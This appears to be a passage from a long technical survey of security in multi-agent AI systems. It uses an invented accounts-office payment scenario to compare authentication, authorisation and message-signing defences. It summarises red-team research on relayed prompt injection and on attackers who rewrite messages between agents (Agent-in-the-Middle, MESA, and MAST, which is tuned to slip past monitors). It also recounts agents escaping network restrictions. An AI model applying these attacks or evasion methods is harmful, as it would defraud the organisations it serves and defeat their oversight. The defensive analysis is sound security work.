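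Which checks work depends on when the attacker inserted the hostile text. If he altered an approved description, the company can detect the change by comparing the description's hash with a stored one. If the text was already hostile when the company approved it, the hash matches, and the description really comes from the server it names. Vassilev and colleagues mention third-party plugins among the risks of the AI supply chain, but their index lists only model poisoning under that heading. In a similar case, they treat "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants a document in a database for a model to retrieve, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, so they classify it by its mechanism rather than by the word "poisoning".

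Impersonation can be an attack on a model if a model does the identity check. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. This counts as evasion in the NIST classification, though it is also impersonation in the ordinary sense. A multi-agent system would have the same weakness if it relied on a model to judge from a message's wording whether the orchestrator wrote it.

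### A difference in kind or in degree

The best argument for a difference in kind is that forgery would still work if ordinary software replaced the models. If the payment agent were a fixed program that carried out any order bearing a valid token, the thief's forged approval would work at least as well, since the program wouldn't query a strange amount. By contrast, if the company replaced its classifier with hand-written rules, the thief would have no training set to poison. Forgery needs only a receiver, whether or not it is a model, that trusts the wrong evidence of identity. The identical-text argument also supports a difference in kind. A better classifier could in principle resist an adversarial invoice, but no improvement to a model would let it distinguish two identical inputs.

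Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) make a broader claim in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They argue that multi-agent systems bring "qualitatively distinct" vulnerabilities, and they list 193 threats. The list is weak evidence for that claim because they drafted it with generative AI and required the model to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of single models. That procedure will produce differences whether or not they are important. One certified professional then did the initial review.

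The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that monitoring agents one at a time misses some dangers "by structural design, not merely by degree of coverage". It is describing harm that emerges when agents interact and no single agent has been compromised. Forgery partly supports this argument, because an inspector who tested the payment agent and the orchestrator separately might find nothing wrong with either. But the inspector could find the false order by comparing their records, as auditors do in companies without any AI. The argument shows that someone must examine the connections between agents, but not that false messages between them are a new kind of problem.

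Origin matters in the pipeline too. With a poisoned training example, the developer has accepted material from someone who should have had no say in what the model learned. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes and that developers check their downloads against them, the same kind of check that exposes a tampered message. They also cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Inspecting training data can therefore fail to reveal an attack, just as inspecting a perfectly forged message does.

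Both groups of attacks also exploit a weakness in language models, which receive data, instructions and often the sender's name in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. A model can be trained to give some sources priority over others, an approach the notice in the Federal Register calls an instruction hierarchy. This works only if the model has reliable information about the source, so a forged label can undermine it. Hossain and colleagues divide an agent into layers for perception, reasoning, action and interaction, and they also blame weak isolation for letting a fault in one layer spread to the others.

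The word "pipeline" can be defined broadly enough to cover forged messages. The glossary in the NIST edition includes the deployment stage, in which a developer builds the model into a business application. Under that definition, the payment agent is still in the pipeline while it pays invoices, and a forged order is an attack on the pipeline's last stage. A forged order can also affect the first stage, because the false approval becomes a poisoned training example if the company later trains a model on its message logs.

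These points show that the categories overlap, but their fixes aren't interchangeable. Checking a dataset's hash doesn't help once a model has been trained on a bad version, because the fault is then in the model and no check on origin will remove it. A check on the sender stops a forged order before the model reads it. The case that impersonation, forgery and tampering differ in kind from pipeline attacks is therefore stronger, at least when the attacker's text looks like ordinary business. Network security has dealt with attacks of this kind for decades.

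Relayed injection differs from other prompt injection mainly in degree, because the hostile text travels further and may reach an agent with more authority. Neither field can handle it alone. Training can make the invoice reader less likely to follow a planted instruction, but Vassilev and colleagues write that current measures do not give full protection. Identity checks will pass whatever the invoice reader sends, because the messages do come from it. The company still has to set authorisation rules for which payments may go ahead on the invoice reader's report alone.

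## What authentication and authorisation can guarantee

Cryptographers usually judge a protocol by whether it stays secure against an attacker who controls the entire network. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao set out this model in 1983, in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. Their attacker sees every message and can block it, change it or resend it later. He can also send his own messages under any name, and he may be a legitimate user with his own keys. But he can't break the cryptography, so without the right key he can't read an encrypted message or produce a valid signature.

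The intruder who changes an account number at a gateway and the thief who resends an old payment order are weaker versions of this attacker. The attacker model applies whether people, ordinary programs or language models write the messages, so results from network security carry over to agents.

One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows how a protocol can fail even if nobody breaks its encryption. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message with her name attached in plain text. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for the named sender and sending it back. An attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and sends it on to Bob. Bob's program decrypts the message and encrypts it for the attacker, who can then read it. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted part prevents this attack.

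The security model assumes that honest participants keep their keys secret and follow the protocol. An agent can do both and still serve the attacker if a relayed injection leads its language model to write what the attacker wants. Bob's program also did the attacker's work, and a change to the message format fixed that, but no format can show a language model which sentences in an invoice to disbelieve.

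### Encryption that ends at a broker

Suppose the accounts office and its payment provider exchange messages through a broker, a service that collects messages from many senders and delivers them. Like the gateway in the tampering example, the broker sits between two TLS connections and has each order in plain text. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a broker decrypts the traffic legitimately. Neither end sees a certificate error, because both connections are working correctly.

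The orchestrator's identity is lost at the same point. Mutual TLS lets the payment agent verify that the broker is calling, but the broker has to supply the orchestrator's name, typically in a header, and the payment agent can't check that name independently. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices, lists proxies, API gateways, load balancers and protocol translators among the components that cause this loss. It therefore covers proof of identity inside the message as well as on the connection.

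### A signed message, field by field

To protect an order all the way to the payment agent, the orchestrator can sign the order itself. A2A 1.0.0 has no format for this, so the two companies would have to agree on one. A sensible minimum is six fields:

*m* = (sender, recipient, task, time, one-time number, body)

The orchestrator signs *m* with its private key, much as an owner signs an agent card. If anyone then changes a field in *m*, the signature check fails.

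| Field | Attack that it stops |
|---|---|
| Sender | A thief writes an order in the orchestrator's name. The payment agent looks up the orchestrator's key under that name, and the thief's signature doesn't match it. |
| Recipient | A dishonest payment agent forwards its order to a second one at another bank, which would pay the same bill again. |
| Task | An attacker takes the orchestrator's "approved" from a 40-euro task and attaches it to a 40,000-euro task. |
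| Time | A broker holds back an order and delivers it a month later, after the company has cancelled the purchase. |
| One-time number | An attacker resends the order within minutes, while its time is still acceptable. |
| Body | A broker changes the amount or the account number. |

The fields only help if the payment agent's program checks them, which it should do before the text reaches the model:

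1. It finds the sender's public key on its own list of approved keys and verifies the signature.
2. It confirms that it is the named recipient, and that the task is open and belongs to this sender.
3. It compares the time with its own clock and rejects any order that is more than five minutes off in either direction.
4. It rejects the order if it has seen the one-time number before. Otherwise it stores the number.

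The program needs to remember each number for only ten minutes, the longest that an order could remain acceptable. (An order stamped five minutes ahead of the receiver's clock stays valid until five minutes after the stamped time.)

A signature doesn't hide the order from the broker. To hide it, the orchestrator would also have to encrypt the body for the payment agent. A signature also can't stop the broker from discarding the order, but if orders were numbered consecutively, the payment agent could detect the gap when the next one arrived.

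A harmless intermediary can also break a valid signature. Budzyn and colleagues describe how an agent that reads a message in JSON, a text format for structured data, and writes it out again may change the spacing or the order of the fields. They recommend using CBOR, a binary format, with a standard signed wrapper to keep the bytes stable.

### The confused deputy

A valid signature shows that the orchestrator wrote the order. The payment agent still has to decide whether to carry it out, and it can decide wrongly even if it checks a permission for every order.

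Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

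The user had no right to use that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler had one set of permissions from the company and another from the user who ran it, and it had no way to indicate which set it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference to a file that also carries the right to use it. A user without that right would have had no capability to pass to the compiler.

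The payment agent is a deputy of the same kind. Suppose the bank lets it transfer up to 50,000 euros. If the agent's program checks only that limit, anyone who can get an order accepted, including a trainee whose own limit is zero, can spend up to 50,000 euros.

A deputy doesn't have to be a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access but let them use a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents reached the internet through that service, which could make outside requests on their behalf.

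### Tokens that name the user and the agent

To avoid the mistake, the payment agent has to learn on whose behalf the orchestrator is acting. OAuth has a standard procedure for this called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. In the accounts office it could run as follows:

1. The clerk logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token in her name.
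2. The orchestrator sends the clerk's token and its own to the authorisation server, and asks for a token it can use with the payment agent.
3. The server checks its policy and issues a new token with the clerk as the subject and the orchestrator as the current actor. The token is valid only at the payment agent, for a short time and for the permissions listed in it.

Eon's engineers lacked this information about the user when they put A2A into production.

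RFC 8693 also permits a token that names only the clerk. The payment agent then can't tell the orchestrator from the clerk, and neither can an auditor reading the log. The same problem arises when people give an agent their own password, which NIST's post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, describes as already common. The post recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

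If the orchestrator passes the job to another agent, the next token can record the whole chain of actors. But under RFC 8693, the receiver bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The chain therefore helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't by itself reduce what the last agent may do.

That reduction has to come from the permissions in the token. At each hop, an agent should be able to remove permissions but never add any. What an agent may do is then the overlap of three sets:

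allowed actions = user's rights ∩ task's permissions ∩ acting agent's rights

NIST mentions two specifications that support this. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe a permission in detail, whereas older tokens often carried a broad label such as "payments". Transaction Tokens, still in development, carry the authorisation through a chain of people and agents and allow its scope to narrow along the way.

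A token also needs protection against theft. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the client to prove with every request that it holds a private key tied to the token, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it. The DPoP proof covers the address and the type of request, but not the body. A broker could still change the account number, so the signature on the order is still necessary.

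### Why the payment agent refuses 9,000 euros

Suppose the clerk may pay up to 10,000 euros, but the task she has started permits only 500. A planted instruction in an invoice misleads the orchestrator's model, which orders a payment of 9,000. The orchestrator's program signs the order. The signature, time and one-time number are all valid, and the task is open.

The payment agent's program then applies the lower of the two limits, the task's 500 rather than the clerk's 10,000, and refuses the order for 9,000. If it had checked only the clerk's limit, it would have paid. The order was authentic and within the clerk's authority, so only the task limit prevented the payment.

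The program must also keep a running total. Otherwise a misled orchestrator can send eighteen orders for 500 euros each, every one within the limit, and the company loses the same 9,000.

Even with a running total, 500 euros can go to the thief. To prevent that, the permission has to limit who can be paid as well as how much, for example by allowing payments only to accounts in the supplier's records.

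Something outside the orchestrator's model has to set the limit of 500, preferably before any agent opens an invoice. If the model can request a token for any amount up to the clerk's 10,000, a misled model will request 9,000, and the payment agent will find the order within its limit. Setting the limit is easy when the clerk types in an amount, but harder when she asks the orchestrator to pay whatever is due this week, because she may not know the total herself. The company could use the total of its open purchase orders, provided that it records its purchases carefully.

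The refused order might go to the clerk for approval. NIST warns against relying on human approval too often, because people who receive many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A clerk who gets one request a month is more likely to notice a strange account number than one who gets forty a day.

### Signed envelopes and credentials for one task

Two research proposals from October 2026 address messages that cross several organisations. Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange combine most of the measures above in one architecture. Every agent gets a decentralised identifier, a globally unique name that its owner controls and that others can use to look up the agent's public keys. Each agent also holds verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from an issuer about what the agent may do. Permissions expire when the task ends, so a thief cannot use them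 later.

The public keys and the register of revoked credentials are stored on a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger that only approved organisations can write to. The agents keep the credentials. If monitoring shows that an agent has been taken over, a program on the ledger replaces its keys or revokes all its credentials. For messages, the design combines mutual TLS between neighbours with a signed envelope.

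The most unusual component is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The orchestrator could attach a proof that its order is for no more than 500 euros, and an intermediary could check the proof without seeing the amount. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious order also passes if it stays within the rule. An order to send 480 euros to a thief's account would have a valid proof unless the rule also covered the payee.

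They report no measurements and call their study "primarily theoretical", but they expect difficulties in practice. Proofs are slow to produce, though quick to check, and this delay adds to the model's own. Each agent along a chain adds a proof to the envelope, so the envelope grows. A revoked agent may still be able to connect for a short time, until the ledger confirms the revocation. In the standard they discuss, signatures designed to withstand quantum computers take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common current type.

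Much of the protection comes from the short-lived credentials and the signed envelope, neither of which requires a blockchain. A single company could keep its agents' keys in an ordinary database. A blockchain makes more sense when several companies don't trust any one of them to run the registry, but they would still have to agree on who may issue credentials.

### Sending one message over several routes

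MIRROR, the design by Lun and colleagues, uses no signing keys. The sender transmits the same message over several routes, such as different brokers, and the receiver accepts the version that a majority of the routes deliver.

With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and the other two carry only the 32-byte hash. The receiver accepts a message if at least three of the five routes deliver the same hash, and takes the text from any route whose message matches it. A broker can change the account number and recompute the hash to match, but the receiver will reject the altered message because only one route delivers that hash. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the five, so an attacker can't lower the threshold by blocking traffic. Adding the time and a sequence number to the message protects against replay.

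The hash involves no secret and, as Lun and colleagues stress, authenticates nothing. Everything depends on most of the routes being honest. Suppose there are three routes, and an attacker controls each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. He has a majority if he controls exactly two or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The chance that the attacker can alter a message falls from 10 per cent with one route to 2.8 per cent with three, but only if the routes fail independently. If two of the three brokers rent their servers from the same company, an attacker who controls that company controls a majority of the routes. If he has a 10 per cent chance of controlling it, his chance of altering a message is again 10 per cent, the same as with a single route.

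The loss can also be partial. Let all three routes depend on a common component that the attacker controls with probability 0.08, and let each route have just enough separate risk to bring its total to 0.1. That separate risk is *q* ≈ 0.022, and the probability of a corrupted majority becomes

0.08 + 0.92 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) ≈ 0.081

About three quarters of the improvement has gone.

Lun and colleagues state the same point as a rule that a company can check in advance: no single provider, region or administrator may carry a majority of the routes. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider. If the five are split two, two and one among three providers, a majority of the routes survives the loss of any one provider. An attacker then needs two of the three providers to control a majority. If he controls each provider independently with probability 0.1, he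 succeeds with probability 0.028, the same as with three separate routes. With five fully independent routes, that probability would fall to about 0.009. A company may not know that its routes share a dependency, for instance when two providers resell the same underlying service.

They tested MIRROR with five routes on 1,298 programming problems and multiple-choice questions. Most of the tests used AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with the agents arranged in four ways. Without a defence, the attacker spoiled between 1.4 and 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the framework, the arrangement and the kind of task. With MIRROR, the attacker spoiled none as long as only a minority of routes were corrupted. In a test on programming problems that varied the number of corrupted routes, the share of spoiled tasks jumped to 100 per cent once three of the five were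 corrupted.

Lun and colleagues note that this jump follows from the design, so the experiment mainly shows that their program does what they intended. It can't show how well MIRROR would work across real brokers, because all the "routes" were parallel requests from one program to a shared backend, which by their own rule counts as a single point of failure. They didn't measure the delay that the extra routes cause or compare MIRROR with signatures.

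MIRROR was compared with a language model that judges each message before delivery. The judge also brought successful attacks close to zero in the AutoGen and CAMEL tests, but in CAMEL it blocked between 10 and 44 per cent of harmless outputs. In a further test with MetaGPT, a framework whose agents write software together, the judge used 35 times as much model text as the unprotected system. MIRROR needs no extra model calls because it never interprets the message.

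If the accounts office uses MIRROR with five routes through five brokers, three of the brokers can read every invoice, where previously one could. MIRROR also does not stop a thief who has the orchestrator's credentials for all five routes, since he can send the same false order over each.

### The cost of keys

Lun and colleagues designed MIRROR to work without keys because they consider keys too much work to manage. Each company has to issue a private key to every agent, store it safely, replace it regularly and tell its partners which public keys are current. An error at any of these steps can stop legitimate payments or leave a stolen key in use. Lun and colleagues also worry about storing keys inside agent frameworks, whose components tend to leak what is in their context.

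Kasselman and colleagues answer both concerns, at least within a single organisation. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity. Cloud operators already issue such identities automatically with SPIFFE, an open framework that gives each workload a short-lived credential and renews it before it expires. A stolen credential therefore soon stops working, even if nobody notices the theft. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys for agents because such keys don't convey an identity and tend to stay in use for a long time.

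Preventing leaks requires that the language model have no access to credentials. The surrounding program holds the key and signs on the agent's behalf, so prompt injection cannot make the model reveal it.

Even with automation, the company and its payment provider must each decide which credential issuer to trust, and for which agents. With MIRROR, they don't have to make that decision, but the company has to find brokers that fail independently, which may be harder. Lun and colleagues call signatures the better choice wherever a key-management system already exists, because a signature exposes tampering even on a single route.

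### When a misled agent signs

Even if the model can't access the signing key, the surrounding program can still sign what the model writes. If a relayed prompt injection made the invoice reader report that the finance director had approved 9,000 euros for a new account, the invoice reader's program would sign the report with all six fields valid, and the report would pass every check.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness" and must not automatically lead to trust. It mainly proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, a separate piece of ordinary code, checks every action against a written policy before the action happens. The model's output cannot change the policy or bypass the check.

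In the accounts office, the reference monitor would sit in front of the bank's transfer function. The false report might lead the orchestrator's model to order the payment, and the payment agent's model might act on that order. The monitor's code would still compare 9,000 with 500, however persuasive the thief's text was, because it doesn't read that text.

Computers have long been able to keep instructions and data apart by preventing the processor from running anything stored in memory marked as data. Language models have only training and formatting to separate the two. Attackers have repeatedly overcome both, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers always will.

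It therefore recommends tracking data from outside the model as well. A program could label the account number "from a supplier's document" and refuse to send money to any account with that label. The program could remove the label after checking the number against the supplier's records, a step known as endorsement. But a model mixes everything in its context, so its output has to inherit the labels of all its inputs. After a few steps, everything in the system is labelled untrusted, and the agents can't do anything useful. Reports with fixed fields help somewhat because the program can label each field separately, provided that ordinary code fills in the fields whose origin is certain.

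One objection is that capable agents will find a way around any such barrier, as OpenAI's did. The paper replies that some requests in that incident never passed through a check, and that established principles would have closed these gaps in the barrier. This reply is fair but limited, because a missing check is easier to identify after an incident than before it. The paper also analyses eleven other attacks retrospectively, without testing its recommended defences against them.

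It also acknowledges its largest unsolved problem, which is how to turn a request in ordinary language into a precise policy. If a second language model writes the policy, the limits on the agent's actions again depend on a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. Payments are one of the easier cases because amounts, accounts and suppliers are already recorded as numbers and lists. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is harder to enforce because it gives the reference monitor no definite values to check.

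### Work on agent identity at NIST and the IETF

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), which proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Much of the paper consists of questions about how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict the agent's actions in full. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

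The project would begin with agents inside a business and leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase, so the initial work would not cover a fake invoice reader that a thief runs on his own server. Booth and colleagues list MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the relevant standards, but not A2A.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the project and had released a summary of the responses by November 2026. At that time the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "soliciting comments" and still described the project as a potential one. (SI stands for Super Intelligence, which the page uses where the concept paper had AI.)

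Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A draft gains some standing when a working group adopts it, which means the group has agreed to develop the text, but it may still change a great deal or never become a standard. WIMSE, the working group responsible for workload identity, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, and has replaced it with a version under the group's own name. The July 2026 text, which was labelled "informational", describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol.

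Several other drafts, all individual submissions, cover narrower questions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that an agent can act for a user across more than one hop and keep evidence of the user's consent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), by an Anthropic employee, is meant for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent has an identifier that the platform never reassigns, and uses a statement signed by the platform to obtain access tokens. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), by two Huawei employees, applies the WIMSE group's earlier work to agents.

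An accounts office buying agents today can build on OAuth, mutual TLS and SPIFFE, which are widely used. It has to choose among drafts and extensions for the signed payment order and the limit that shrinks at each hop, and its payment provider may not support them.

### The four cases against each control

The table assumes that developers have set up each control correctly and that the attacker hasn't stolen a private key.

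| Control | Impersonation | Forged message | Tampered message | Relayed injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS with a verified server certificate | Stops a false server at the genuine address, but not one at a look-alike domain | No protection against a stolen bearer token | Protects the connection, but not inside a broker | None |
| Mutual TLS with a list of approved certificates | Stops it on direct connections | Stops it on direct connections; behind a broker, proves only that the broker is calling | Same as TLS | None |
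| Signed message with a list of approved keys | Exposes the false agent's messages, but doesn't protect files already sent to it | Stops it, including through a broker | Detects any change | None; the genuine agent signs the hostile text |
| MIRROR | None | Stops a forger who can send over only a minority of the routes | Stops it while most routes are honest | None |
| Token for one user, agent and task, with limits on amount and payee | Limits what the false agent can do elsewhere, but doesn't protect files sent to it | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
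| Reports with fixed fields and no free text | Blocks added instructions, but not false data | Blocks added instructions, but not false data | Blocks added instructions, but not a changed account number | Blocks the planted instruction, but not a false account number |

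## Experiments in which the attacker alters messages in transit

Several research groups have tested systems in which agents exchange messages without signatures or any other integrity check. In these experiments, the attacker controls one or more channels between agents but none of the agents, which keep their own models, instructions and tools.

The success rates therefore apply only when the attacker can already read and rewrite traffic. The researchers don't estimate how often attackers gain that access. If an intruder had a 1 per cent chance of taking over the accounts office's gateway this year and a 90 per cent chance of success from there, the company's risk from this attack would be 0.9 per cent for the year.

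### Agent-in-the-Middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), an attack that several later studies reuse. The attacker picks one agent as the victim, reads everything the other agents send to it, and can change what it receives. The attacker knows what task the system is working on, but not which models it uses or how its agents are connected, and can't tamper with messages between other agents or with any tools or databases.

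Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker's own language model reads the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It compares them with what it wrote in earlier rounds and judges whether the system is moving towards his goal.
3. It writes a new message to suit the victim's role and delivers it to the victim.
4. The victim replies, and its reply goes to the other agents as usual.

The victim writes the reply in step 4 and nobody alters it, so its signature would be valid, as in a relayed injection. Only a check on the message the victim received would expose the attack.

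The attack had two versions. In the denial-of-service version, the attacker tried to make the system refuse the task. In the targeted version, the goal depended on the task. On biology and physics questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the attacker tried to shift the final answer four letters along the alphabet, so that A became E. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, the attacker tried to make the finished program include an extra function that would list the files in users' directories.

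He and colleagues built the systems in AutoGen and CAMEL, with GPT-4o as the default model for the agents and the attacker. They tested four communication layouts. In the chain, three agents act in order, and each receives messages only from the one before it. The tree has two parents with two children each, and the children exchange messages about the task before reporting to their parent. In the complete layout, all three agents receive one another's messages. The random layout has four agents, with new connections for every task. The victim was the second agent, except in the tree, where it was one of the children.

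The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in per cent, across both frameworks and all the task sets in each column.

| Layout | Wrong letter (MMLU) | Extra function (code) | Refusal (all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.4–93.1 | 95.2–98.5 | 84.5–99.3 |
| Tree | 40.7–52.3 | 90.4–94.7 | 69.5–93.7 |
| Complete | 43.9–72.6 | 92.4–96.3 | 74.8–97.1 |
| Random | 40.8–61.2 | 73.1–82.6 | 63.8–96.3 |

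He and colleagues suggest that the extra function succeeded so often because it doesn't interfere with the code that solves the problem, so the other agents have little reason to object. A changed answer is easier to notice. Their results show that refusal was the easier goal only on the exam questions, although they write that it was consistently easier. On the programming problems, the extra function had the higher success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

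The researchers attribute the chain's weakness to its single path, which makes every later agent depend on what the victim passes on. In the complete layout, the other agents can challenge a strange request. In the tree, the attacker loses control once the children have reported to their parent.

The attacker's position mattered at least as much as the layout. When He and colleagues moved the attack in the complete layout, an open discussion, from the second speaker to the third and last, its success rate on the biology questions in AutoGen rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent, slightly higher than in the chain. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised its success rate from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent.

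The wording of the attacker's instructions also affected success. He and colleagues wrote three versions, each claiming more expertise, offering more evidence and taking a firmer tone than the last. In AutoGen's complete layout, success with the wrong letter rose from 13.6 per cent with the mildest version to 43.9 per cent with the strongest. They used the strongest version in all their other tests, so the main results describe a persuasive attacker.

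Some of the figures are unreliable. The main results for CAMEL on biology give 48.7 per cent for the tree and 68.2 per cent for the complete layout, but two later tables reverse them. The 43.9 per cent for AutoGen also appears in a comparison of models, but there it is the figure for an attacker using the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and the figure for GPT-4o is 57.9 per cent. These errors don't change the overall finding, but they make small differences between layouts weak evidence.

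He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which works much like a chain, the extra function got into the program in 75.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, the attack never succeeded when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer. Those two agents discuss matters such as what kind of product to build, and ChatDev sets a goal and a form of output for each phase. Attacks on the chief technology officer and the programmer, who take part in the coding, succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 per cent of cases. The ChatDev results support the earlier advice to restrict what an agent can send, although the restriction did not prevent attacks where the expected output was code.

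Neither of the attacker's goals on the exam questions closely resembles a theft from the accounts office. An attacker who controls a channel can stop the work by blocking messages, without persuading any agent to refuse, so the refusal results mainly show that one agent's refusal can spread to the rest. The wrong letters, E to H, weren't among the possible answers, so a line of ordinary code could have rejected them, but a similar check on account numbers would accept a false one of the right length.

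### Newer models and the effect of layout

Lun and colleagues, who designed MIRROR, repeated AiTM in 2026 with Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt the attack from its published description because no official code was public. In AutoGen, it succeeded on every programming problem in every layout. In CAMEL, its success rate averaged 37.0 per cent on HumanEval and 27.5 per cent on MBPP, while He and colleagues had reported between 73 and 99 per cent. In MetaGPT, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 90 per cent on HumanEval and 100 per cent on MBPP.

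The attack still works on newer models, but its success depends heavily on the framework. The lower CAMEL figures could come from the model, the rebuilt attack or other differences in the set-up, and Lun and colleagues treat the absolute numbers only as indicative. They also found no consistent effect of layout, and conclude that it doesn't predict how well a system resists the attack. On exam questions in CAMEL, success ranged from 1.4 to 89.8 per cent across the four layouts, but it didn't fall steadily as the agents had more connections.

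A larger study helps explain why layout has such different effects. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) intercepted one channel at a time and replaced its messages with plausible but false information, without elaborate persuasion. A language model wrote the false messages to suit the sender's role. They counted an attack as successful only if the system had solved the same task correctly without it. They repeated this for each channel in eight layouts, with five open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With their other tests, this came to about 240,000 runs.

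One of their three kinds of task resembles the work of the accounts office. Five customer-service agents decide whether to approve a refund, exchange or repair, and each sees only the records its role requires. In one example, a false message from the database agent leads the system to approve a request it should have denied. The attack's average success rate in this setting ranged from about 35 per cent in a chain to 10 per cent in a mesh, where every agent can talk to every other. The average was at most 7 per cent when identical agents debated a question they had all received.

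Li and colleagues attribute this difference to which agents have access to the facts. The debaters can check a claim against the question, whereas the agent that decides on the refund has to rely on the database agent's account of the records. The same explanation may apply to AiTM, because He and colleagues gave the question only to the first agent in their chain, so the second agent knew only what reached it through the attacker. Some of the apparent effect of layout may therefore come from how many agents have independent access to the facts.

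Damage was also concentrated in a few channels. In customer service, the most damaging 20 per cent of channels accounted for 59 per cent of the successful attacks. In the accounts office, the most damaging channel would probably be the one from the invoice reader to the orchestrator, because no other agent sees the invoices. Adding more agents to discuss the payment wouldn't help if they all got the account number through that channel. It would help to give one of them access to the supplier's records to check the number against.

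Li and colleagues tried to find such channels before an attack by combining features of the layout with tests of how much the system's accuracy fell when they removed or blanked a channel. The highest-ranked tenth of channels accounted for 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5 per cent for a random tenth. But even putting a detector on the highest-ranked fifth prevented only 32.2 per cent of attacks. An attacker could also use the ranking to choose targets. Attacks that altered the two highest-ranked channels at once succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for two random channels.

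The study included only 20 customer-service tasks, and a language model helped to score the results, but it is still better evidence about false business data than the exam questions are. The findings also apply beyond tampering, because Li and colleagues measured the effect of false content in a channel, however it got there. A misled invoice reader that sent the same false report under its own valid signature would probably do the same damage.

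None of these tests used the most capable commercial models of 2026. *SAIGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence and tests it against intercepted messages, used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, by default.

### Small changes over several rounds

AiTM relies on open persuasion, so a monitor that reads the messages has a fair chance of noticing it. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, an attack designed to avoid such detection. MAST makes small changes over several rounds of conversation and can skip a round if a change would be too risky.

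MAST limits visible change with two measures of similarity between the original message and the altered one. Both rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. One measure compares the subject, verb and object of the main statement, and their average similarity must be at least 0.80. The other compares the whole messages, whose similarity must exceed 0.92. If MAST can't find a suitable change within both limits, it forwards the original message.

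These limits keep the wording close to the original but don't limit the consequences of a change. A long report with an altered account number would probably pass both limits, because almost all of the text would be the same, but a signature check would still detect the change.

Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to plan the attack. During training, the model tried alternative next steps against simulated systems, and GPT-4o estimated how much damage each step would do. Wherever one step was clearly better than another, the pair became a training example. Training raised the success rate from between 32 and 36 per cent across the three groups of tasks to between 75 and 90 per cent. The trained model was also a better attacker than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro working from instructions alone.

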